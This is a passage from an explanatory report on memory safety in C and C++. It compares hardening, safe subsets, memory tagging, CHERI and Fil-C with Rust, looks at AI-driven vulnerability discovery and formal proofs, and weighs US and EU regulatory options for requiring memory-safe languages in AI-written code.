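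The checks slowed the software only slightly, partly because the compiler removes those it can prove unnecessary and because Google left a few speed-critical passages unchecked after reviewing them. The rollout still took more than a year of testing and gradual release, since every hidden error that a check catches becomes a crash. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes this work, which Google did with Apple.

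These checks cover only accesses that go through the library. If a programmer takes a plain pointer to the list's first item and reads `pointer[8]`, the library does not check the read. Hardening also doesn't catch most temporal errors, such as using a reference to an item after the list has moved to a larger block of memory. According to Google, spatial errors made up 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers were known to have used over about a decade, so even perfect bounds checking would not have prevented many of them. Google is now moving its C++ to "Safe Buffers", a style in which every buffer access has a bounds check.

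C++26, the newest version of the language, makes hardening part of the standard. Dargo (2026) explains in *C++26* that all three major libraries already had hardened modes, but each worked differently. Sutter notes in *Poll* that C++26 also removes undefined behaviour from reads of uninitialised local variables. Programs get both improvements by recompiling, although heap memory can still hold old data.

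### Restricted C and C++

MISRA C, the best-known safe subset, is a set of rules the motor industry wrote for embedded software. It bans `malloc` and `free`, so a program can't use a heap block after freeing it. It also bans recursion (functions that call themselves), which lets engineers calculate how much stack a program will need. Pointer arithmetic must stay inside the original array, but no tool can decide in every case whether a program obeys this rule, and C doesn't check it at run time. The bans suit an engine controller, but a web browser could not work without the heap because it has to open pages of any size.

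Some C++ designers, including Sutter, want "profiles", which are sets of rules a programmer can switch on for a piece of code. The compiler would then reject some dangerous operations and add run-time checks to others. The standards committee left profiles out of C++26. Lifetimes are the hardest part to check, because a C++ function's signature doesn't specify how long a returned reference stays valid.

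Bounds annotations add some of the information that C leaves out. The previous section used the declaration `int sum(const int *a, int n)`, in which nothing connects `n` to the array. In Checked C, an extension that Microsoft Research introduced in 2015, a programmer can write:

```c
int sum(_Array_ptr<const int> a : count(n), int n);
```

Checked C lets a programmer declare that an array `a` has `n` items. The compiler then either proves that each access is in range or inserts a check. Programmers can convert a project one function at a time, but Checked C does not stop a program from using memory it has already freed.

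### Memory tagging and capability hardware

With memory tagging, every small piece of memory has a tag, and every pointer carries a tag in its unused upper bits. The processor compares the two at each access and stops the program if they differ. When a program frees a block, the allocator changes the block's tag, so old pointers no longer match.

Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension, uses four-bit tags, which have 16 possible values. If the allocator chooses tags at random, a bad access has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. An attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of success within 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)^11 ≈ 51%), although each failure crashes the program and may alert its owner. Tagging is therefore better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. A software version, HWASan, uses eight-bit tags and misses about one bad access in 256, but *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and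 Gordon, 2026) cites measurements in which it runs 132% to 268% slower than unprotected code. Arm's extension avoids most of that work by using hardware, but it runs only on chips that support it.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces a 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that contains the address, the exact limits of the object and the permitted operations. The processor checks every access against those limits. Software can't forge a capability, because any tampering clears a hidden mark that the hardware requires.

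A capability's bounds don't expire when memory is freed, so freed memory needs separate protection. One system, Cornucopia Reloaded, delays the reuse of freed blocks and periodically searches memory to cancel the capabilities that still point to them. This adds a lot of overhead for programs that allocate constantly. *CHERI-D* (2026) reports that Cornucopia Reloaded slowed one such benchmark, a network simulator, by 104.6%. CHERI-D instead gives each object an identity, so the program can reuse memory immediately and searches are much rarer. On the SQLite database, however, the two systems had almost the same average overhead, 6% for CHERI-D and 7% for Cornucopia Reloaded.

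*CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) reports that a later version did better, with an average overhead of 1.7% on a standard set of programs. On a multithreaded set, its overhead was 0.7%, compared with 4.3% for Cornucopia Reloaded, and its worst case was 2.1%, compared with 22.6%. These figures exclude the overhead of CHERI itself, because the baseline was a CHERI processor without protection for freed memory. The tests also used only two processor cores, on a reconfigurable chip. This protection requires new hardware and recompiled software.

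### Do the partial remedies add up?

Combining several of these remedies might bring C code close to the protection of Rust or Go. Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* by adding Checked C, HWASan and two memory allocators to C programs, separately and together. One allocator, MarkUs, reuses a freed block only after finding no remaining pointers to it. The other, FFMalloc, never allocates the same address twice.

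Checked C with either allocator covers five of the six kinds of error considered, and protects uninitialised variables only partly or not at all. Those five kinds account for 12,287 of the 12,306 CVEs in the six categories, or 99.8%. That percentage overstates the protection because it relies on what each tool's designers say it prevents, not on a test of each CVE. The six categories also omit data races, and many uninitialised reads appear under other headings in the vulnerability catalogue.

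After an automatic tool added Checked C's annotations to 33 benchmark programs, 14 did not compile. All 14 used the same system for running threads in parallel. Programs that combined HWASan with Checked C crashed as soon as they tried to allocate memory. Both allocators worked with Checked C and still stopped the attacks they were designed to stop.

Rust had the lowest median running time on seven of nine tasks, and Laramore and colleagues report that the protected C programs were 1.5 to 4.5 times slower than Rust. The programs come from a public speed competition, so differences between the entries account for part of this gap. Some of the figures also conflict, since the paper describes allocator slowdowns of more than 70% on tasks such as counting DNA sequences but also says that FFMalloc alone made that task 3.7% faster. The incompatibilities are stronger evidence than the exact slowdowns.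 The comparison also left out Fil-C, which doesn't need to be combined with other tools.

### Checking which object a pointer belongs to

A tool that checks only whether an address is valid can miss a write to the wrong object. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a 2025 flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image tool. The flaw let an attacker choose the position at which the program wrote into a buffer, and so write past its end into another live object. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around each object and detects writes that land in them, but it missed this write because the destination was inside an object that the program was using.

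Their own tool, PTSan, gives each object a number and stores it in the upper 16 bits of every pointer to the object. A lookup table lists each object's start and length. At each access, the program looks up the number and checks that the address is inside that object. The table below gives the overhead and the results of an independent set of tests that Davis and colleagues report. The figures for SoftBound+CETS and Fil-C come from earlier publications and are only roughly comparable.

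| Tool | Extra running time | Memory used | Accesses to another live object caught | Temporal errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 117% | 3.3 times | 90 of 126 | 32 of 40 |
| SoftBound+CETS | 140–161% | 2.7 times | 126 of 126 | 40 of 40 |
| PTSan | 57% | 1.01 times | 126 of 126 | 40 of 40 |
| Fil-C | up to about 300% | not reported | not tested | not tested |

PTSan's overhead is low partly because it has only 65,536 numbers to assign to objects. Seven of 17 demanding benchmark programs needed more, although 91% of a broader collection did not. The tool also reuses numbers, so an old pointer can occasionally pass the check if a new object at the same address receives the same number. On real server programs, the overhead ranged from nothing measurable for Apache to 44% for NGINX, another web server.

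### How Fil-C works

Fil-C, by Filip Pizlo, removes the limit on the number of objects and the element of chance. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* explains the method, which is easiest to follow with one block of memory:

```c
int *a = malloc(8 * sizeof(int));
```

Suppose the block occupies bytes 1000 to 1031. Fil-C puts a small header just before it, which records that the block ends at 1032. The pointer `a` has a visible part, the address, which the program can change, and a hidden part, which the program can neither read nor change. The hidden part also holds 1000, the start of the block.

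Before each access, the program compares the address with the start in the hidden part and the end in the header. The expression `a[8]` refers to address 1032, so the program panics. `a[1000]` refers to address 5000, which may lie inside another live object, but the program still panics because 5000 is outside the block that `a` came from.

When a program stores a pointer in memory, for instance in a linked list, the visible address goes into the object as usual. The hidden part goes into a separate block of the same size, which Fil-C creates when the program first stores a pointer in that object. No pointer in the program can reach this block, so if an attacker overwrites the visible address, the hidden part still refers to the old object, and the next access outside that object fails. If two threads change a pointer at once, the program may get the address from one pointer and the hidden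 part from another, but the check then fails. In Go, the equivalent mismatch can corrupt memory.

When the program calls `free`, Fil-C changes the end recorded in the header to 1000. No address is now in range, so every copy of the pointer stops working. But if the allocator gave the same bytes to a new object, the header would describe the new object and the old pointers would work again. Fil-C therefore uses a garbage collector, which releases the bytes for reuse only when no usable pointer to the old object remains. According to Fil-C's *Fil's Unbelievable Garbage Collector*, the collector redirects old pointers to a permanent "freed" marker, so a forgotten pointer doesn't keep the block occupied forever. The collector runs alongside the program, and threads never pause for longer than a few instructions, according to Alden's *Fil-C* (2025).

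In Fil-C, an object that contains pointers takes twice as much memory, plus its header. Early versions ran about 200 times slower than ordinary C, and a later one about ten times slower. The project's documentation now describes a slowdown of about four times as a bad case. Pizlo's own measurements show a median slowdown of four times, according to forum users who discussed his 2026 talk in a thread titled *Fil-C*, while the creator of SQLite measured six times for his database. The slowdown depends on the program. Alden noticed none when he used a Fil-C build of Bash, a command-line shell, since Bash mostly waits for other programs.

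Existing code often needs few or no changes to work with Fil-C. Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer, found that many libraries and applications ran unmodified, and Pizlo has built most of the software for a complete Linux system. But Fil-C can't link with code from other compilers, including Rust's, so owners have to recompile every C and C++ component with it. The Linux kernel and Fil-C's own runtime still need an ordinary compiler. In October 2025 the project had one active contributor, which is a risk for anyone who depends on it.

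Fil-C's checks stop at the edge of an allocation, so it can miss an overflow inside one:

```c
struct user { char name[8]; int is_admin; };
```

If a C struct contains an 8-byte array `name` followed directly by `is_admin`, a write to `name[8]` changes the first byte of `is_admin`. Fil-C permits the write because both fields belong to the same object, so the user may become an administrator. A forum participant ran a program with an overflow inside one object, and Fil-C did not catch it. Rust would catch it because it checks each index against the array's own length.

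### Zig's checked mode and the argument with Rust

In July 2026, Kelley proposed an optional mode for Zig that would work like Fil-C and leave the existing build modes unchanged. According to *New Proposal by Andrew*, a discussion on a Zig forum, he estimated that programs would run between normal speed and six times slower. Some participants wanted the mode for network services and for running old C libraries safely. Others thought Zig should finish its planned features first, or favoured compile-time checks.

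Memory arenas are a particular difficulty for Fil-C. An arena is one large block of memory that a program hands out in small pieces and frees all at once. Zig programmers use arenas heavily, but Fil-C treats each arena as a single object. If a web server kept every visitor's data in one arena, an attacker with one bad pointer could read all of it. A separate arena for each visitor would limit the damage. In a comment reproduced in *Purely Technical Discussion*, Pizlo called the simplest combination of Zig and Fil-C useful but "somewhat anticlimactic", because Zig already checks bounds in more detail. He suggested that in the checked mode Zig's allocators should pass each request to Fil-C's collector, which would treat every piece as its own object.

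Kelley and Pizlo, who object to Rust's unsafe blocks, have a point about programs that mix languages. A Rust program that calls a C library, as Bun's port does, loses the compiler's protection inside that library, while Fil-C protects the library too.

Rust offers more in other respects. Its compiler rejects many errors before anyone runs the program, while Fil-C turns them into crashes. Sarnacki points out that a large C program may contain a great many errors, each a possible crash for its owner to fix, and that attackers have sometimes exploited the ability to crash a program. He also argues that developers seldom have to choose between Fil-C and Rust with unsafe code, because programs that could tolerate a garbage collector often need no unsafe code in Rust, and programs that do need it often can't tolerate a collector. Fil-C is probably the quickest way to get strong protection for an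 existing C program that can tolerate running several times slower. The case for it is much weaker for new code, which an agent can write in a safe language from the start.

### Can AI find the flaws first?

If AI could find and fix nearly every memory error in C code, the choice of language would matter less. In 2024 Google reported 26 flaws that AI-written fuzzing programs had found in open-source projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One of the flaws, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades.

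The numbers have since grown much larger. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Claude model had contributed 22 fixes to Firefox 148. Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote in a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that reports to the kernel's security mailing list had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers.

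Neither count separates memory errors from other flaws, so we can't tell from them how many flaws a safe language would have prevented. They also don't show that C code is running out of flaws. Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, which would eventually shrink the backlog, but in March reports were still arriving at the higher rate.

He also noticed that different people had begun reporting the same bug almost every day. Such overlaps could be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the first search found half of the second one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 200. In practice the estimate would be too low, because people who use similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws. Tarreau gave no count of duplicates.

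Finding flaws faster may not make up for writing code faster. The number of flaws in a program at any time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Flaws in Android last 2.5 years on average, so a project that adds 100 a year would contain about 250 at that lifetime. If AI shortened the lifetime to six months, the project would contain 50. If agents also wrote four times as much code with the same rate of flaws, it would contain 200. A memory-safe language reduces the number of flaws added each year.

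Attackers have the same tools. Mozilla expects defenders to benefit, because attackers used to profit from flaws that only months of expert work could find. A developer can also search a new version before releasing it. But this protects users only if the developer runs the search, fixes what it finds and gets users to install the fix, while an attacker may need just one missed flaw. Readers of the two LWN articles expected small projects in C to suffer most, since many of their maintainers lack the time or desire to use AI. The duplicate reports support this worry, because a criminal could also find a bug that two strangers found in the same week.

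In the Firefox discussion, Tarreau argued that AI puts all languages on the same footing because it finds complicated logic errors, which occur in every language. He thought that working around a strict compiler might cause more logic errors. The August 2026 audit of Rust packages confirms that AI finds flaws in Rust too. But Android's figures suggest that logic errors usually do less damage than memory errors.

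### What a proof about C has to establish

Keller thinks proofs can replace both the search for bugs and strict languages like Rust. He argues that Rust's rules exist for people who forget which part of a program owns a pointer, and that an AI does not forget. Experiments by Sun and colleagues count against this, since some of the best agents left out length checks when similar code nearby lacked them. But his proposal can work even if an AI does forget, because a mathematical tool checks its work.

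In his method, a person describes what the system should do, and an AI turns the description into a model in Event-B, a mathematical notation for a system's states and the events that change them. Another AI session translates the model back into plain language so the person can compare it with what they intended. A program called Rodin then tries to prove that no event can break the model's rules. If a proof fails, the AI corrects the model and tries again. Once every proof succeeds, a generator produces C code that nobody needs to read.

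Keller's example is a crossing where two roads must never both have a green light. If the AI adds an event that turns one light green without checking the other, the proof fails. A Rust compiler would accept the same mistake, because it involves no memory error. He also cites line 14 of the Paris Metro, for which engineers generated 86,000 lines of code from more than 110,000 lines of a similar kind of model. According to industry reports, nobody found a bug after the proof was complete.

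The example supports proofs more than it supports C, because the Metro's engineers generated Ada, a stricter language. The proof covers the model, so the generator also has to be correct. If it generated Rust, the compiler could catch some of the generator's mistakes. The method also produces new programs, so it doesn't help the owner of an existing C kernel unless someone replaces the code.

Proving something about existing C means writing down facts that the language never recorded. For the `sum` function, a programmer using Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, might begin like this:

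```c
/*@ requires n >= 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \initialized(a + (0 .. n-1)); */
int sum(const int *a, int n);
```

The conditions require that `a` points to at least `n` readable items and that the program has stored a value in each. The tool has to prove that every caller meets these conditions and that the loop stays within those items, which usually needs another statement about the loop. In C, adding two numbers whose total is too large for an `int` is undefined behaviour, so the proof also needs a limit on the values. A function that writes through one pointer while reading through another needs a statement that the two don't overlap. If other threads can change or free the array, the proof also has to cover them.

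In Rust, the signature `fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32` specifies that the items exist, hold valid numbers and won't change during the call. The compiler checks this for every caller in safe code. If the total overflows, the program panics or the value wraps around, depending on the build settings, and neither is undefined behaviour. A person or an AI can then focus on proving that the function returns the right answer. The team that checked part of Linux's camera code took advantage of this by rewriting the C in safe Rust before starting its proof.

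Proofs about real C programs are possible but have taken a lot of work. The best-known proof covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, and took around 20 person-years. AI will probably reduce that work considerably, and low-level code needs such proofs in any language. *Verification of a Generational Garbage Collector* (2026) describes a proof for a program that manages and reclaims other programs' memory, a task that a safe language's ordinary checks can't cover. The researchers built the proof in separate parts so that others could reuse some of them for OCaml's collectors.

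## What would a requirement say, and would it work?

No government appears to require memory-safe languages, and official advice does not treat AI-written code differently from human-written code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full to software makers from December 2027, but a draft standard under it accepts a safe language as one of several ways to comply. The effect of a stricter rule would depend on the software. On rough assumptions, it could remove up to about 63% of the vulnerabilities in an operating system written in C and C++, but only about 2% of those in web applications, which are most of what AI builds.

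### Advice in the United States

CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) lists practices that CISA and the FBI consider exceptionally risky in software for critical infrastructure, including cloud services and embedded systems. The agencies call it "dangerous" to start a new product line in a language such as C or C++ when a memory-safe language is "readily available". They ask makers of existing products in those languages to publish a roadmap for removing memory errors, starting with the most important components, which are typically those that face the network or handle encryption.

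The first version, which the FBI also published, asked for roadmaps by 1 January 2026. After 78 public comments, the agencies issued a second version in January 2025 with nearly the same deadline, the end of 2025. The first version accepted hardware that prevents memory errors as an alternative to a safe language, but the second recommends safe languages for all new product lines and presents hardware and compiler protections as short-term measures. A product doesn't need a roadmap if its maker has announced that support will end before 2030.

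The agencies write that the guide "imposes no requirement", so a company that missed the deadline broke no rule. The guide may still have legal effects later. Livesay reported in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (2025) that stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for making software companies liable for insecure products.

The guide that the NSA and CISA published in June 2025 is less demanding. The NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether safe languages were practical for them, and said they didn't need to rewrite all their existing code. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the agencies' advice to recognise where other languages "remain practical necessities". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*, the agencies acknowledge obstacles including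 old code that is hard to separate, slow calls between languages, and missing tools and libraries. AI agents have since made missing libraries easier to write, but they don't make calls between languages any faster.

On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord, two former leaders of CISA's Secure by Design programme, founded a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they argue that the industry's incentives reward speed over customers' safety, and that software makers should bear the responsibility. They plan to measure the state of software security and to influence the market and public policy. Their first podcast series is about why memory errors have persisted for decades. The institute can't make rules, and its founding statement doesn't propose a rule for AI-written code. Its discussion of AI is about using AI to find old defects.

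### What European law will require

The Cyber Resilience Act, already in force, covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. It takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025) reproduces the two requirements closest to memory safety. Makers must limit a product's attack surface (the places where an attacker can reach it) and reduce the impact of incidents with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques". Neither requirement mentions a programming language, and a program in C could meet both.

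Technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission wants regulators to presume that a product complies with the Act if it meets the relevant harmonised standard, a European standard written to match the law. Following the standard is optional. The standards body ETSI describes its draft standard for web browsers as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the Act.

ETSI opened 17 draft product standards for comment in August 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026) reports that by 11 November none had legal effect and their wording was still changing. Most products fall outside all 17 and will rely on more general standards, which are also unfinished.

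The draft for operating systems deals with memory safety most directly. In an interim version from April, ETSI's *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), the measures depend on the product's use. The system in a Bluetooth speaker that never connects to the internet needs none of them, while routers, phones and servers need dozens. Makers of those more exposed products must do at least one of the following:

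- write the product in a memory-safe language and document any unsafe features;
- run it under a tool that detects memory errors until the tests have covered 95% of its statements;
- test its inputs at their limits, for example one more than the maximum, while watching for memory errors.

The last option is the weakest. It would catch the `name[8]` error from the first section, but would probably miss a use of freed memory that occurs only when two events arrive in an unusual order. Whichever option they choose, makers must also show that the product blocks certain kinds of memory error.

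Neither the American advice nor the April draft has separate rules for AI-written code. The closest equivalents are projects' own policies, such as the Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted contributions, which does not stop agents from writing C.

### Rules about the language

The simplest requirement would ban new code in memory-unsafe languages. A company could enforce it on its own agents with a build step that rejects any change that adds a C or C++ file. Enforcement would be harder for a regulator, which would have to inspect source code that companies rarely publish. Developers could evade the ban by adding new C to existing files. If the ban covered existing files too, it would block repairs. Mozilla, for example, could not fix a faulty C++ component of Firefox without rewriting it in a memory-safe language. Most of the burden would fall on kernels, drivers and old C projects.

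A rule that made memory-safe languages the default but allowed justified exceptions would permit those repairs. Agents would write new components in a safe language unless a named person approved an exception, for example because no Rust compiler supports the chip. The company's reviewers would check the reasons for exceptions, and an outside assessor could examine a sample.

Developers could evade this rule by giving poor reasons. Under ETSI's safe-language option, a product fails if any use of unsafe features lacks a documented explanation of the remaining risk. Bun still had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe` in July. An agent could quickly write a plausible explanation for each, but an assessor who spent two minutes on each would need about 433 hours, or 11 working weeks. A plausible explanation can also be wrong, as happened with the flaw in Linux's Binder driver. The rule works best when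 exceptions are few enough for a person to read them all.

A limit on unsafe code, such as 5% of the lines in each component, needs less judgement because a tool can count the lines. But the percentage is a poor measure of safety. Android's Rust and Bun's port both have about 4% unsafe code, so both would pass, although Bun's is much less well contained. The limit would reject the wrappers that agents wrote for two C libraries in the *Crustify* experiment, which had 16.6% because their purpose is to call C.

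The limit would also encourage bad practices, because an agent could meet it by padding the component with safe code, moving work into a C library, or wrongly declaring an unsafe function safe. Bun's `PathString` had a function wrongly declared safe, which let safe code read freed memory. A better rule would restrict unsafe code to certain places, such as packages that specialists maintain and review.

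### Roadmaps, purchasing and liability

A company that publishes a roadmap makes a public commitment. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, written with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand, explains how to prepare a roadmap. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists elements such as phases with dates, a date from which new systems will use memory-safe languages, and a plan for components from outside suppliers.

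Customers and journalists would do most of the checking. Under CISA's test, the maker must show "a reasonable effort" to follow the roadmap, which a company could do with vague targets and little work. The burden is light for a large company but heavier for a small supplier whose product is mostly other people's C libraries, because the supplier can't set dates for code it doesn't control. A roadmap would affect AI agents only if the company turned its dates into instructions and build checks.

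A purchasing condition gives the job of checking to a buyer with something to withhold. A government department could refuse software that does not meet a stated level of memory safety. Buyers would need a common scale, and ETSI has published a draft of one. Eftimakis, in *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*, describes its five levels:

| Level | What the maker does |
|---|---|
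| 0 | follows basic practices in an unsafe language |
| 1 | adds code review, analysis tools and fuzzing |
| 2 | enforces memory safety through a safe language, proofs, or protective hardware or software |
| 3 | does the same for the outside components it can control |
| 4 | covers the whole system, including the trusted code underneath |

Eftimakis works for the CHERI Alliance, which promotes one of the technologies that can reach the top level. Still, the scale would help buyers spot a common form of evasion. A supplier could honestly describe its own Rust code as memory-safe even if most of the product's running time is spent in a C library. Such a product might reach level 2 but not level 3. The expense of proving a level would burden small suppliers most, and the condition would not cover free software or a web service that nobody formally buys.

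Liability would let customers claim compensation after an attack, so courts would do the checking. A court might ask whether a careful company would have used C for a new network service in 2026, and CISA's guidance could serve as evidence that it would not. Companies could try to exclude liability in their contracts, or put risky products into subsidiaries with few assets. Customers would also have to show that a particular flaw caused the loss, which is difficult when attackers leave few traces. One advantage is that liability could cover a missing authorisation check as easily as a memory error. A badly designed liability law could deter volunteers from contributing to projects that companies use for free.

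### Requiring a result

A rule could also specify the result, such as "the product must block out-of-bounds writes", and let makers choose how to achieve it. Owners of C programs could then use Fil-C or new hardware, and makers of new products could use Rust. The burden would fall on makers whose products can't run slower or switch chips.

ETSI's April draft contains tests of this kind. To check protection against use of freed memory, the assessor allocates a block, frees it, then tries to read and write to it. The product passes if the attempt triggers an error handler or stops the program. An ordinary build of a C program would often fail this test.

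But the test covers only the easiest case, an immediate access through the old pointer. A product that relies on memory tagging would pass because that access fails. An attacker can instead wait until the program has reused the block, when the old pointer may have a 1 in 16 chance of working. A good test would therefore repeat the access many times after reuse. Eftimakis notes that ETSI's draft scale separates protection that always works from protection that works with some probability, so buyers could see the difference.

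Makers could also switch the protection off after the test to make the software faster, so assessors would need to test the version customers receive.

### Who would need exemptions

Embedded systems are the clearest case for an exemption. Some chips have a C compiler and little else, so new products for them would be exempt under CISA's condition that a safe language be "readily available". ETSI's draft also includes a measure that requires makers to show that security mechanisms don't delay tasks beyond their documented deadlines, and a garbage collector or extra checks might cause such delays. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) quotes the MIT professor Stuart Madnick, who thinks speed is now a weaker reason to use C and C++ in many applications. He still sees a case for them in some defence systems and in programs that need enormous computing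 power, such as some AI models.

Certified aviation and medical software is expensive to change for another reason. Its makers have to give regulators evidence that it works, and replacing the code means gathering much of that evidence again. AI translation would save only the time spent writing the new code. The benefit of replacing it may also be small, since a flight controller that follows MISRA C never frees memory and may have no network connection. Applying the rule at the next major redesign would be cheaper than setting a fixed date. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional group, compares ETSI's draft levels with the assurance levels that engineers already use in aviation and industrial control. Regulators could use these levels to introduce memory-safety requirements gradually.

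Volunteer projects have no budget for compliance. If a car maker builds a volunteer's C library into its cars, a rule should put the duty on the car maker, which can pay for a translation, isolate the library in a sandbox, or choose another one. CISA takes this approach to other flaws in its guidance, asking companies to check the open-source components they use and to contribute to them. The Great Refactor would also spare volunteers by paying for such libraries to be rewritten.

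Each exemption weakens the rule, and the code that most needs an exemption is often the most exposed to attack. In a 2024 statement that Fozi cites, Google said it had hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and that rewriting all of it would probably be impractical. If existing code is exempt, its flaws will remain until people fix them or replace the code.

### How many vulnerabilities could a rule remove?

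**An illustration, with assumed figures.** The share of vulnerabilities that a language rule can remove is at most

U × M × E

where U is the share of vulnerabilities that arise in unsafe languages, M is the share of those that are memory errors, and E is the effectiveness of the switch, meaning the fraction of those errors that it prevents.

Suppose E is 90%, a little below the 94% reduction implied by the cautious comparison of Android's Rust with its C and C++. For an operating system written entirely in C and C++, U is 100% and M is about 70%, judging by Microsoft's figures. The rule then removes 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the vulnerabilities. For AI-built web applications, suppose M is 50% and U is 4%, which is roughly the largest share of non-web projects in the collection by Deng and colleagues. The rule then removes 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8%. The middle row of the table assumes that a fifth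 of the vulnerabilities in all AI-written code arise in unsafe languages, but nobody has measured that share.

| Software | U | M | Removed, all flaws equal | Removed, memory errors count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system in C and C++ | 100% | 70% | 63% | 86% |
| All AI-written code (a guess) | 20% | 50% | 9% | 47% |
| AI-built web applications | 4% | 50% | 2% | 15% |

The last column allows for severity. If memory errors make up a share s of all vulnerabilities (U × M) and each does w times as much damage as another flaw, the share of damage removed is

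E × ws / (ws + 1 − s)

The guess for all AI-written code is that memory errors make up 10% of flaws (s). If each one does 10 times as much damage as another flaw (w), memory errors cause 1 / (1 + 0.9) = 53% of the damage. The rule removes 90% of that, which cuts total damage by 47%. Without the severity weighting, the rule looks marginal because it removes only 9% of flaws.

Android's figures for 2022 support a weight of about ten for operating systems. Memory errors made up 36% of the vulnerabilities and 86% of the critical ones, so a memory error was about 11 times as likely to be critical as another flaw ((0.86 / 0.36) / (0.14 / 0.64)). Chromium's records are similar. In March 2019, according to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, only about five of 130 public critical bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. That puts memory errors at about 96%, the same share the formula gives for the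 operating system before the 90% effectiveness is applied.

By contrast, about two thirds of the web application vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed were high or critical. A memory error there could be at most about 1.5 times as likely to reach that level, since no share can exceed 100%. With w at 1.5, the rule removes less than 3% of the damage. The 15% in the table is therefore much too high, and a weight taken from phones should not be applied to online shops.

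All these figures are upper limits. If exemptions covered a quarter of the memory errors, the operating system's 63% would fall to 47%. A rule for new code would also take effect gradually. About half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old, so the rule's effect after one year would be roughly half the figure in the table. The figures also don't account for new problems that the switch could introduce, such as the 19 regressions in Bun's port.

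### Testing the arguments

The strongest argument for a requirement is that a compiler checks every line even when nobody reads the code. The experiments on existing C and C++ projects support this, because agents often left out length checks. Android's record suggests that a safe language prevents nearly all such errors in new components.

Supporters also argue that agents have removed the extra work of switching to memory-safe languages. This is mostly true for new code, since agents do about as well in Rust as in C and C++ on the available tests and use only modestly more tokens than in Python. It is much less true for old code without good tests, because experts still have to supervise the translation.

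The claim that companies won't change without a rule has weaker support. Google moved Android to safe languages without a legal requirement, and Meta's engineers have greatly increased their use of Rust. But these are rich companies with large security teams, and they bear some of the harm from their own vulnerabilities. Zabierek and Lord's point about incentives applies better to a maker of cheap routers, whose customers suffer the attacks and can't judge the code before buying.

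Critics are right that a language rule would miss most flaws in AI-written applications. It would also put almost no burden on those applications, because they already comply. The danger is that a company treats compliance as proof of security. CISA's list of bad practices reduces that risk more than a language rule alone would, because it covers database injection and command injection as well as unsafe languages, with a recommended remedy for each.

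Kernels and drivers need unsafe operations, which rules out a complete ban but not a safe default with exceptions. The claim that C can be made safe by other means is partly right, and a rule that specifies results rather than languages would allow Fil-C. Hardened libraries alone would not satisfy such a rule, because they do little to prevent programs from using freed memory.

Another objection is that a rule would encourage bad Rust. A company facing a deadline could have agents translate its C quickly and leave thousands of unsafe blocks in the result, or write unsound wrappers around the old libraries. Evidence from Bun and Rust packages that wrap C makes this a realistic concern. The concern is strongest for rules with fixed dates and percentages. A rule limited to new components would create less pressure to translate working code.

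### Should it matter who wrote the code?

An attacker can exploit a memory error whether a person or an AI wrote it. To justify a special rule for AI-written code on safety grounds, supporters would need to show that AI writes more memory errors than people do in comparable C code. No study in the earlier sections shows that. The study by Sun and colleagues doesn't because they chose places where people had already made the same mistakes.

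Authorship is also hard to establish, since a developer can delete the traces that AI tools leave in a project's history. Much code has mixed authorship. If an agent writes a function, a person changes three lines and another agent renames the variables, it is unclear whether a rule about AI-written code would apply. A rule that applied only to declared AI code would penalize developers who declared it honestly, and it could block AI-written repairs to C programs while letting people add new C.

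A company can still sensibly set stricter defaults for its agents, because it knows which tools it runs and an agent doesn't need months to learn Rust, as a human C programmer might. CISA's advice depends on whether a safe language is readily available, and agents make one readily available to more teams. But this argument is about the effort of adopting a safe language, so it applies equally to a person who uses an agent for help.

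Chromium's rule of two follows the code's exposure instead. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) dates it to 2019. A component may have no more than two of these properties:

- it handles untrustworthy input;
- its implementation language is memory-unsafe;
- it runs with high privilege, meaning wide access to the user's data and system.

Suppose an agent writes a decoder for PNG images from the web. A C++ decoder running in the browser's main process would have all three properties, and Chrome's security team would generally refuse the change. The agent could instead write the decoder in Rust, or keep the C++ and run it in a sandbox that passes only simple pixel data to the main process. C++ would be acceptable in the main process if Chrome could prove cryptographically that the images came from a trusted company, such as Google itself. The rule is the same whether a person or an agent wrote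 the decoder.

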